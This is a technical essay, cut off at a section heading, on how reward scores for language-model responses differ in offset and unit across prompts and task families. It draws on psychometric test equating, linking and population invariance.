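# Putting reward scores from different prompts and task families on a common scale

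## Rewards, prompts and the ways scores are compared

A reward score is a number that rates how good a response to a prompt is. The prompt is the text a language model receives, such as a question or a request, and the response is the text it produces. Developers use reward scores to train language models, select training data, compare finished models and decide which of several models should answer a question. Most of these uses involve averaging scores from different prompts, sorting them into one list or applying one cutoff to them all. This makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and often they do not.

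Researchers in educational testing have worked on a similar problem for about a century. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) recounts how, in 1925, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone placed the Binet–Simon intelligence tests, designed for children of particular ages, on one continuous scale. Testing agencies now use a strict procedure called equating to make scores from different editions of an exam interchangeable. Language model training has its own routine for adjusting scores prompt by prompt, but it is far from clear that this routine achieves anything like equating.

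### Where the numbers come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call such a distribution a *policy*, and they use the same word for the language model being trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) translate the other terms into statistical language: the prompt is a covariate, the response is a draw from a conditional distribution, and the reward is a latent quality that nobody observes directly.

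Developers usually build a *reward model* by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it on human choices between two responses to the same prompt, most often with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this kind of reward model from an *outcome reward model*, which learns from answers labeled right or wrong and outputs a probability of correctness. A *judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses, and a *rubric judge* grades them against a written list of criteria. An *automatic checker* is an ordinary program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and usually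 returns 1 or 0.

A *task family* is a set of prompts of one kind that are all scored in the same way. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how to select responses by score, uses three. The first is requests to an assistant, where humans rate the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The second is news articles to summarize, where each summary is scored by the share of the important content it recalls. The third is instructions that a program can verify, so each response passes or fails. The paper reports each result in its own units, which is sensible because nobody knows how many points of helpfulness a pass is worth.

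### What a policy gradient does with a reward

Much reinforcement learning on language models uses a *policy gradient* method. The model being trained, called the policy, generates one or more responses to a prompt. A scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make each response slightly more or less probable. Lambert breaks this update into two factors, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely and a number for how good the response was. The parameters move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and they move further when its magnitude is larger.

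The raw reward can serve as that number, but it is noisy. If all the scores on a prompt lie between 0.8 and 1, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, even the poor ones, and the policy improves only because the better ones get slightly larger pushes. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, typically the mean score of the responses sampled for the same prompt. The result is called the *advantage*, which is positive for responses that score above the baseline and negative for those below it.

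A baseline *b*(x) that depends on the prompt x alone has no effect on the expected update. The probabilities π(y|x) of all responses y sum to one, whatever the parameters are, so

E[ b(x) ∇log π(y|x) ] = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

By the same argument, adding a constant to every score on a prompt does not change the expected update, but multiplying those scores by a constant multiplies the prompt's contribution to the update by the same constant.

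### An offset, a unit and a bend

A simple model separates these two distortions. Let q be the quality of a response on some scale that all prompts share, and let r be the score that the scorer reports. Then

r = a(x)q + c(x), with a(x) > 0.

The *prompt offset* c(x) shifts every score on a prompt by the same amount. For example, a judge might add half a point to every poem, good or bad. The *prompt unit* a(x) stretches or compresses the differences between scores. A judge might spread computer programs over the whole range from 0 to 10 but keep all essays between 6 and 8, so that the same gap in quality is worth several points for programs and a fraction of a point for essays. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt gives a(x)(q₁ − q₂), which removes the offset but not the unit.

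Scorers also differ from one another in these ways. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that a reward model's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the average gap between good and bad responses can't be compared across reward models. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared the scores of six video reward models with human ratings of the same test set, after mapping every output to a range from 1 to 5 for display. Two of the models scored most videos near the bottom of the range, two scored many near the top, and another produced scores clustered in a few narrow peaks. When each task family has its own scorer, these differences also appear between prompts from different families.

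The bunching also shows that the formula stops working when a scorer bends the scale as well as shifting and stretching it, so that differences shrink near the top or are lost to rounding. No choice of a(x) and c(x) can restore a difference that the scorer has rounded away. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct values and gave tied scores in two thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates. A pass/fail checker is the extreme case, since it gives 0 to everything below some threshold of quality and 1 to everything above it.

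### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only the order matters, so any transformation that preserves order is allowed. On an *interval* scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, and only changes of the form x′ = ax + b are allowed, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Averages are safe on an interval scale but can mislead on an ordinal one. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, compares minerals of hardness 2, 3 and 4 with three minerals of hardness 3, so both groups average 3. Replacing each number n with 2ⁿ preserves the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8.

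Stevens did not want to forbid averaging ordinal scores, because it often leads to useful results. Moses cites the test theorists Lord and Novick, who held that such a procedure should be judged by how useful the resulting scale is. Larroulet Philippi argues that many real scales lie between ordinal and interval. For example, a researcher who knows that no step on a scale is three times as large as any other knows more than the order, but less than an interval scale requires.

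Reward scores add a complication that Stevens's scheme leaves out. Celsius has the same zero and the same size of degree everywhere, but the zero and unit of a reward score can differ from prompt to prompt. We can therefore use the scores to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to compare responses to different prompts, and an average across prompts is hard to interpret.

### What "the same score" could mean

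Suppose a policy's responses average 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.2 on a hard one, and one response to each prompt scores 0.7. With each prompt's mean score as the baseline, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.5, so training makes the response to the easy prompt less likely and the response to the hard prompt more likely. These advantages don't show whether the two responses are equally good.

If a policy's average score is 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.2 on a hard one, a response that scores 0.7 on the easy prompt may be equal in quality to one that scores 0.7 on the hard prompt. This is true if both prompts have unit 1 and offset 0, so that scores equal qualities. The policy is then much better at the easy prompt. But the same scores can also arise if the scorer adds 0.4 on the easy prompt and subtracts 0.3 on the hard one. In that case the two responses have qualities of 0.3 and 1.0, and the policy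 is equally good at both prompts, with an average quality of 0.5 on each. The scores fit both accounts equally well. Reading advantages as qualities on a common scale assumes the second account, and checking that assumption requires outside information, such as a response of known quality on each prompt.

Two responses that both score 0.7 rank differently within their prompts if scores average 0.9 on one prompt and 0.2 on the other. When scores run from 0 to 1, at most a third of those on the first prompt can be 0.7 or lower, and at most two in seven on the second can be 0.7 or higher. A score of 0.7 is therefore in the bottom third on the first prompt and the top third on the second.

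If the scorer is an outcome reward model, equal scores on different prompts could mean an equal probability of being correct. This holds if the model is calibrated on each prompt, meaning that 70 percent of the responses to that prompt with a score of 0.7 are correct. Calibration over a whole dataset is a weaker property. Responses with a score of 0.7 might be correct 90 percent of the time on easy prompts and 50 percent on hard ones, which would still average 70 percent if there were equal numbers of each.

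Value to the user is a separate matter. A correct answer to the hard prompt might save somebody a week, while an answer to the easy one saves only the time it takes to look something up. Value also depends on the alternative, and on the easy prompt the user could ask again and expect a response that scores above 0.7. A reward model trained only on choices between responses to the same prompt has no direct evidence about either factor.

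### Five uses and what they require

Which of these meanings matters depends on how the scores will be used. In the table, *order* means which of two scores is higher, *differences* means how much higher, and *levels* means the numbers themselves, including zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the effect of a prompt offset on several operations, including ranking, filtering and comparing policies on identical prompts. The other entries follow from the formula r = a(x)q + c(x) and how each method works.

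| Use | What must be comparable | Effect of a prompt offset | Effect of a prompt unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Order within the prompt | None | None |
| Policy gradients | Differences, in one unit for all prompts | None on the expected update | Gives some prompts more weight than others |
| Filtering a dataset across prompts | Levels | Changes which responses stay | Changes which responses stay |
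| Averaging in evaluation | Differences in one unit if all models answer the same prompts; otherwise levels | Cancels on identical prompts; otherwise biases the comparison | Gives some prompts more weight than others |
| Routing queries to models | Order of the models' expected scores on each prompt; differences in one unit if cost counts | None | None without costs; with costs, changes which prompts get an expensive model |

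Ranking requires only that scores be in the right order, but a scorer can fail at this while looking good overall. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random and has an expected quality of about 0.74. In a test on 5,000 prompts, 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, which does not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset and at 0.27 within prompts, and choosing by score captured 21 percent of the gain of perfect selection over random choice.

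Filtering requires scores to be comparable across prompts, but only in their order. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that applying a strictly increasing transformation to all the scores doesn't change which examples are selected, so keeping the top 30 percent of a dataset doesn't require equal intervals between scores. The transformation must be the same for every prompt, and an offset that varies by prompt violates this condition.

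Average scores can rank two models wrongly even when both answer the same prompts, because subtracting the scores cancels each prompt's offset but not its unit. Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.1 in quality on one prompt and worse by 0.2 on another. If one unit of quality adds 3 points to the score on the first prompt and 1 point on the second, the score differences are +0.3 and −0.2, so A has the higher average score although B has the higher average quality.

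Routing means sending each query to whichever of several models suits it best. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, predict from the prompt alone the average reward each of five open models would earn, then choose the model with the highest predicted reward minus λ times the computation it uses. An offset on a prompt raises all five predictions equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The unit does, because λ is a single exchange rate between reward and computation for all prompts. If a scorer doubles the unit on one prompt, the larger model's lead there also doubles, and the router will accept up to twice as much extra computation for the same gain in quality.

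## Why pairwise preferences do not fix a scale across prompts

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt. These choices contain no information about the prompt offset, and they determine the prompt unit only if people's judgments are equally noisy on every prompt.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to response y on prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

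P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. If y⁺ is the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, training minimizes the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

Now add any function c(x) of the prompt to the scores:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),
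so L(r + c) = L(r).

A reward model that adds 100 points to every poem has the same loss as one that adds nothing, and more pairwise preference data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term *feasible set* for the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. They point out that most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. Whether this does harm depends on the application, since the choice of c(x) affects filtering across prompts but not ranking within one. Lazzati and Metelli propose acting to minimize the worst-case loss over the feasible set. This doesn't help much in estimating the difference in quality between responses to different prompts, because that difference could be any number unless something limits c(x).

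### Where a trained network's offset comes from

A trained network still outputs a number for each response, so its scores have some offset on every prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun write the score as a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt x and response y, and η is a list of weights. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is η·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)], so any feature with the same value for both responses cancels.

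Suppose one feature indicates that the prompt asks for a poem. It never differs between two responses to the same prompt, so the loss does not depend on its weight. If training adjusts only η, and no penalty shrinks the weights, this weight keeps its initial value and adds an arbitrary amount to the score of every response to such a prompt.

Other features vary both between responses and between prompts. A network might learn from people's choices that responses with worked examples are better, using a feature that is also active when the prompt contains worked examples. All responses to those prompts would then score higher. This part of the offset comes from generalization, and it may or may not reflect quality. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too, but the loss still depends only on differences within prompts.

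The arbitrariness becomes a practical problem when developers combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of such ensembles, points out that the models may learn different offsets, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. It therefore adds a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also pulls scores toward zero, because it uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure uncertainty and arbitrary offsets would inflate the disagreement. These penalties bring the models' offsets closer together but don't make them correct. If a prompt has only one pair of responses, the penalty in *Helping or Herding?* pulls the midpoint of their scores toward zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

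Even nearly identical prompts can have different offsets. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They found that a reward model from the Skywork series, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. A gap between the average rewards on two such prompts could therefore come from the reward model alone. To remove this effect, they scored both sets of responses under the same prompt, after changing the demographic words in the responses to match it. This works because an answer to one prompt is also an answer to the other. It would not work for unrelated tasks, because even a good sonnet would score badly as a response to a request for a sorting function.

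### The prompt unit and noise in judgments

The Bradley–Terry model sets the size of score differences through an assumption about noise. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each response has a true utility, and the annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

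Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary. With q₁ and q₂ as the qualities of the two responses on a common scale and s(x) as the amount of noise on prompt x, their model is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( (q₁ − q₂)/s(x) ).

Doubling both the quality differences and the noise on a prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, so pairwise preferences determine only the ratio of quality difference to noise. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise scale s(x) is 1 on every prompt x, so the reward difference it learns between two responses with qualities q₁ and q₂ is r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂)/s(x). One unit of quality on prompt x therefore corresponds to a(x) = 1/s(x) units of reward.

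For example, suppose that two answers to an arithmetic question differ in quality by 1, and so do two poems. If the noise scale s(x) is 0.5 for arithmetic and 2 for poetry, 88 percent of annotators choose the better answer but only 62 percent choose the better poem. The reward model learns score differences of 2 and 0.5, so a policy gradient that uses these scores directly gives the same improvement in quality four times as much weight in arithmetic as in poetry. But annotators would make the same choices if the noise were equal on both prompts and the quality gap were four times as large in arithmetic, so their agreement rates can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

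Many datasets contain only one choice per pair, so they don't record agreement. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), who introduce *ResponseRank*, a method for learning preference strength, note that fitting such choices without regularization could push the score differences toward infinity. The network's smoothness helps keep them finite, since similar responses tend to get similar scores. The unit of the score on one prompt therefore depends partly on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

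Score differences still carry some information about preference strength. In simulations with known utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the sizes of the differences learned by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correlated with the true sizes. However, their simulated groups of annotators differed in speed but not in how noisy their choices were, so the result doesn't cover cases where noise varies by prompt.

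### When a prompt's unit can be identified

Some datasets also record how strongly an annotator prefers one response, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues convert this rating into a *margin* m, a known number in the same units as quality, and define a score for each comparison:

t = (q₁ − q₂ − m)/s(x).

They then ask whether knowing t and m for all the comparisons on a prompt is enough to determine s(x).

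One comparison between two different responses is never enough. If m = 1 and t = 1, the quality gap could be 2 with s(x) = 1, or 3 with s(x) = 2. Three responses A, B and C can be enough if annotators compare all three pairs, because the unknown qualities cancel:

t_AB + t_BC − t_AC = −(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)/s(x).

If all three margins are 1, the right-hand side is −1/s(x), which determines s(x). If m_AB and m_BC are 1 and m_AC is 2, the right-hand side is zero and s(x) could have any value.

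The general theorem is that the comparisons determine s(x) and all the compared quality differences if and only if no assignment of one number h(y) to each response reproduces every margin as a difference, m = h(y₁) − h(y₂). Margins of 1, 1 and 2 fail this condition, because assigning 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C reproduces them all. Oddly, the unit stays unknown exactly when the strength ratings add up perfectly. Margins within a prompt also cannot determine its offset, because the offset cancels from every difference.

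Real datasets almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues checked the training data from two public collections of human preferences. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses, and no prompt met the condition. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts met it. These counts exclude comparisons of a response with itself. Even on those 12 prompts, the theorem would not yield s(x) directly, because it assumes t is known and annotators supply only choices and strength ratings.

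Their training method therefore pools information across prompts. A small network predicts s(x) from features of the prompt and keeps it between ½ and 2. Khorasani and colleagues used these predictions in a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On 800 test prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge, their 8-billion-parameter policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO 65.3 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With s(x) fixed at 1, the figure was 56.6 percent.

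The predicted scales are useful, but Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that these scales measure annotation noise. They prove that, without a length correction, two prompts with identical margins and identical rewards per token can get different scales merely because response length varies more on one of them.

### The comparison graph

Offsets are easier to understand using a graph with a point for each prompt and response pair, and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. As Kaufmann and colleagues recount, a classical result from 1957 shows that the data determine Bradley–Terry scores up to a single additive constant exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that you can get from any point to any other by following the arrows. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

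When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the comparison graph has at least one separate piece for each prompt. In a typical preference dataset, each response takes part in one comparison, so the graph consists mostly of isolated pairs. Chatbot leaderboards have far more comparisons for each item ranked. Sun and colleagues cite one with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

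A reward model can still score every response because it computes scores from features that many prompts share, but these features don't replace the missing comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that if a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code, it gives no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges to the true reward up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. This theorem is consistent with the lack of a fixed scale across prompts, because the error it bounds is an average over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. If both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, the theorem covers only differences within prompts.

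### Comparing responses to different prompts

One remedy is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would connect the graph. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason, which is that they should produce more accurate labels. Annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in quality is large, and two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often close in quality. In one example where quality is normally distributed, annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when the spread of quality on a prompt equals the scale of their noise, and 84 percent when the variance of quality is ten times as large. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart because average quality also differs between prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts yield at least as many correct labels on average, provided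 that the distributions of quality are symmetric, have one peak and differ only in location and spread. The proof also requires that the chance of a correct label depend only on the gap and rise more and more slowly as the gap grows.

Sun and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on two datasets, with responses from six language models. They labeled 40,000 pairs using an existing reward model with added noise. They then trained new reward models on these labels, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and scored the picks with the original reward model. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better picks than training on comparisons within the same prompt. The advantage was large when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and smaller when they consisted of the best and the worst.

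These experiments show that training on comparisons across prompts can improve choices between responses to the same prompt. They don't show that the resulting scores share a scale, because the test never compared responses to different prompts. The simulated annotator was a reward model that scored every response, so it could always make a comparison. If it was trained on pairs within prompts, its comparisons across prompts reflect its own arbitrary offsets, and the new reward models learn to copy those offsets.

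Human annotators may not judge responses to different prompts by a single scalar reward. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that comparisons across prompts make sense if people's judgments rest on one. That assumption is plausible for two prompts that differ by one word, but it may fail if the reward changes abruptly from prompt to prompt. "This poem is better than that proof" might mean that the poem fulfills its request more completely, that it is more useful to the person who asked, or that it took more skill to write. Instructions to annotators can specify one of these meanings, but each leads to different offsets. Comparing a poem with a proof may also be harder than comparing two poems that are equally far apart in quality. The chance of a correct label would then depend on more than the gap in quality, and labels for comparisons across prompts could be less accurate.

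Part of this objection is testable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single score can represent a set of preferences exactly only if the preferences' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the score difference. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer a poem to a proof, and 73 percent prefer the proof to an email. Both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds for the poem over the email should be about 2, meaning 88 percent should prefer the poem. If people are instead evenly split between the poem and the email, no single score fits all three comparisons exactly.

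However, annotators' preferences can pass the test and still produce the wrong offsets. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers also fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. For example, annotators who favor poems because proofs are tiring to read could be entirely consistent. Another way to connect prompts is to compare responses with fixed references, as a later section discusses.

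### Regression on ratings

Developers can also ask annotators to rate each response on its own, for example from 0 to 4, and train the reward model to predict the rating. The usual loss is the squared error, which does penalize a wrong offset. Suppose the model's errors on a prompt consist of a shared error b plus individual errors eᵢ that average zero. The mean squared error is then

b² + mean(eᵢ²).

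The Bradley–Terry loss has no term corresponding to b². Accurate ratings imply accurate differences, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on ratings lowers an upper bound on how often the model puts a pair in the wrong order. But a model can get every difference right and still have an offset of any size in its ratings.

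Scoring responses one at a time does not by itself put different prompts on a common scale. Sun and colleagues also propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the other response. The classifier's loss does favor a particular offset. But if all comparisons are within prompts, every prompt has as many wins as losses, so the loss favors centering each prompt's scores near zero. The classifier then learns how good a response is relative to others on the same prompt.

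Evidence is mixed on whether regression on ratings or Bradley–Terry training on preferences works better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two on the same HelpSteer2 responses, and regression did much better. In the tuning runs of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, however, the Bradley–Terry model ordered 74.4 percent of held-out pairs correctly and the regression model 71.8 percent. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt, so offsets between prompts do not affect these figures. A later section covers selection across prompts.

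A reward model trained by regression learns the raters' scale, including their consistent mistakes, because copying their offsets and units gives a lower loss than using the correct scale. Raters may also grade against what they expect from each kind of prompt, so that a 3 for a proof and a 3 for a birthday greeting mean different things. When one group rates the code and another rates the poems, a difference between the average ratings could come from the responses or from the raters, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

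## What test equating means and what weaker links claim

Testing agencies face a similar ambiguity whenever they give a new edition of an exam. If this year's students average five points lower than last year's, the new questions may be harder or the students may be weaker. *Equating* adjusts scores for unintended differences in difficulty between editions, or *forms*, of the same test. Moses explains that once an agency has equated form X to form Y, anyone can use a converted X score in place of a Y score for any purpose.

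Most score conversions achieve less than this. *Linking* is the general term for any transformation from scores on one test to scores on another. Holland's *A Framework and History for Score Linking* divides linking into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Predicting estimates how a person would do on another test, and scale aligning puts the scores of two tests on a common scale. Equating often uses the same formulas as scale aligning, but the tests must meet much stricter requirements.

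### Three formulas

Let X and Y be two tests with means μ_X and μ_Y and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y in some population of test takers. *Linear alignment* converts a score x into the Y score that lies equally many standard deviations from the mean:

l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

The converted scores then have the same mean and standard deviation as Y. Holland traces the idea to at least 1914, when researchers wanted to compare two methods of grading handwriting. One proposal was to multiply each set of scores by whatever factor brought its mean to 50. The statistician Truman Kelley showed that this could give absurd results, and instead subtracted the mean of each set and divided by its standard deviation. Some methods of training language models now do the same to the scores on each prompt, as a later section describes.

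*Equipercentile alignment* matches percentile ranks. If F(x) is the share of the population that scores x or lower on X, and G(y) is the share that scores y or lower on Y, then

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

For example, if 80 percent of people score 62 or lower on X and 80 percent score 115 or lower on Y, a score of 62 converts to 115. When the two distributions have the same shape, equipercentile alignment gives the same answer as linear alignment. When scores bunch near the top of one scale but not the other, the conversion needs to be curved, which equipercentile alignment allows and linear alignment doesn't.

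The formula assumes that some Y score has exactly the right percentile rank, which is rarely true of whole-number scores. Agencies therefore smooth the distributions first. This works for a test with dozens of possible scores but not for a pass/fail checker. If 30 percent of responses pass one checker and 60 percent pass another, no way of converting the first checker's zeros and ones into the second's can make the two distributions match.

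The third formula is *regression*, which predicts Y from X. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores, the linear prediction with the smallest mean squared error is

reg(x) = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

This differs from linear alignment only by the factor ρ, so the two agree when the correlation is 1. Estimating ρ directly requires people who have taken both tests.

Suppose X has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, Y has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation is 0.5. A student scores 70 on X, two standard deviations above the mean. Linear alignment converts this to 100 + 2 × 20 = 140, the Y score with the same standing in the population. Regression gives 100 + 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 120, the average Y score to expect from students who scored 70 on X. These students tend to be closer to the mean on Y, because their high X scores come partly from luck and partly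 from skills that Y doesn't test.

Linear alignment converts 140 back to 70, but the regression of X on Y converts 120 to 50 + 0.5 × (10/20) × 20 = 55. Each regression multiplies the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, by ρ, so a round trip multiplies it by ρ², which reduces it from 20 points to 5 on the X scale. Regression is therefore not symmetric, meaning that predicting X from Y does not reverse predicting Y from X.

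Predictions also vary less than real scores. In this example their standard deviation is 10 instead of 20. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3 percent of students score above 140 on Y, but only about 3 in 100,000 have a predicted score above 140. A college with a cutoff of 140 would admit almost nobody if it used predictions in place of Y scores.

### Six requirements for equating

Moses gives six requirements, drawing on earlier work by Holland and the psychometrician Neil Dorans:

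1. Both forms measure the same construct, meaning the same knowledge or skill. If one form tests algebra and the other geometry, no conversion is fair to everyone.
2. Both forms have the same conditions, including instructions, timing and scoring procedures. Otherwise the conversion mixes the effects of the conditions with the difficulty of the questions.
3. Both forms have equal and high reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from measurement error. A noisier form makes extreme scores more likely, and noise on either form makes the remaining requirements harder to meet.
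4. The conversion is equitable, so that test takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one form. Otherwise some people gain or lose by the form they happen to take.
5. The conversion is the same in every population. If it changes with the group that supplies the data, it reflects who took the tests as well as how hard they are.
6. The conversion is symmetric, so that converting from Y to X reverses converting from X to Y. Otherwise the direction of the conversion affects the result.

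Small changes in testing conditions can greatly affect scores. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American students. After NAEP changed how it measured reading in 1984, the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Later studies found that the changes had several very small effects. None could have caused the drop alone, but together they made a substantial difference.

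A test taker's choice between forms shows why the reliability requirement matters. Someone who expects to fail should choose the less reliable form, because its larger errors give a better chance of passing by luck. Converting the scores doesn't remove this advantage. Moses notes that equating corrects differences in forms' overall difficulty but doesn't reduce the errors that arise because particular questions happen to suit particular people.

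Moses calls the six requirements aspirational and reports that critics have found them vague, impractical or impossible to meet. A 1980 theorem by the psychometrician Frederic Lord implies that strict equating is possible only for perfectly reliable scores, which no real test produces. Specialists have also disagreed about population invariance. In a 1951 chapter that Holland quotes, John Flanagan called comparability for all types of groups "strictly and logically impossible." Twenty years later, William Angoff wrote that a conversion should not depend on the individuals who supplied the data. In practice, agencies make test forms as similar as they can and check whether the remaining differences are small enough to ignore.

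The requirements also apply outside education. Dorans's *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments* restates five of them for health questionnaires, where a faulty score conversion could mislead people about how well a treatment works.

### Measuring population invariance

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced measures of how much a conversion varies between groups. Divide the population into groups, and give each group j a weight w_j, with the weights summing to one. Let e_j(x) be the conversion computed from group j alone, and e(x) the conversion computed from everybody. The *root mean squared difference* at score x is

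RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j [e_j(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y.

The weights can be the groups' shares of the population, or equal so that large groups don't dominate. Suppose an X score of 70 converts to 136 in one group, 144 in another group of the same size, and 140 in the whole population. With σ_Y = 20, the RMSD is 4/20 = 0.2, so the typical discrepancy is a fifth of a standard deviation. A summary measure, the REMSD, averages the squared differences over the distribution of X scores before taking the square root. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) collects studies that apply such measures to five American testing programs.

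Moses reports a caution that these measures can hide how far the groups are from one another, because they compare each group with the whole population. In the example, the two groups differ by 8 points, or 0.4 standard deviations.

Links between different tests often vary by group. The conversion between total scores on the ACT and the SAT, two American college admissions exams, differs for men and women. Moses explains that this is largely because mathematics made up 25 percent of the ACT total and 50 percent of the SAT total in the comparison. In North Carolina, researchers who linked a state mathematics test to NAEP had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

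Links can also go out of date. The National Research Council describes evidence from Kentucky and North Carolina that scores rose more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. As teachers matched their lessons to the state test, that test became easier for each new cohort, while NAEP did not. A link between a reward score and an independent measure of quality could fail in the same way, because training pushes a policy toward whatever the scorer rewards.

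### Aligning random numbers

Linear and equipercentile alignment use only the separate distributions of X and Y, so they don't account for whether people who do well on X also do well on Y. An agency could draw a random number for every student, align these numbers with SAT scores, and get "SAT scores" with the right mean, spread and percentiles. Moses makes the same point about aligning two sets of independent random numbers, which would have no predictive value. The alignment itself makes the distributions match, so the match is not evidence that two scores mean the same thing.

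The correlation shows how much is missing. If we use a linearly aligned score as a prediction of Y, the standard deviation of the error is

σ_Y √(2(1 − ρ)),

while the error of regression has a standard deviation of σ_Y √(1 − ρ²). Predicting the mean for everybody gives an error of σ_Y. With random numbers, ρ is zero and the error of the aligned scores is 1.41σ_Y, which is 41 percent worse than ignoring the scores and predicting the mean. In the earlier example, where ρ is 0.5, aligned scores predict exactly as well as the mean does. They halve the error only when ρ reaches 0.875. Regression halves it at 0.866, and Moses reports that Dorans proposed this value as the minimum correlation for publishing a conversion table between different tests.

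A low RMSD, which indicates population invariance, is useful only alongside evidence that the scores are reliable and measure the same thing. If X and Y are random numbers drawn in the same way for every group, each group gives the same conversion, and the RMSD is zero apart from sampling error.

### Weaker links

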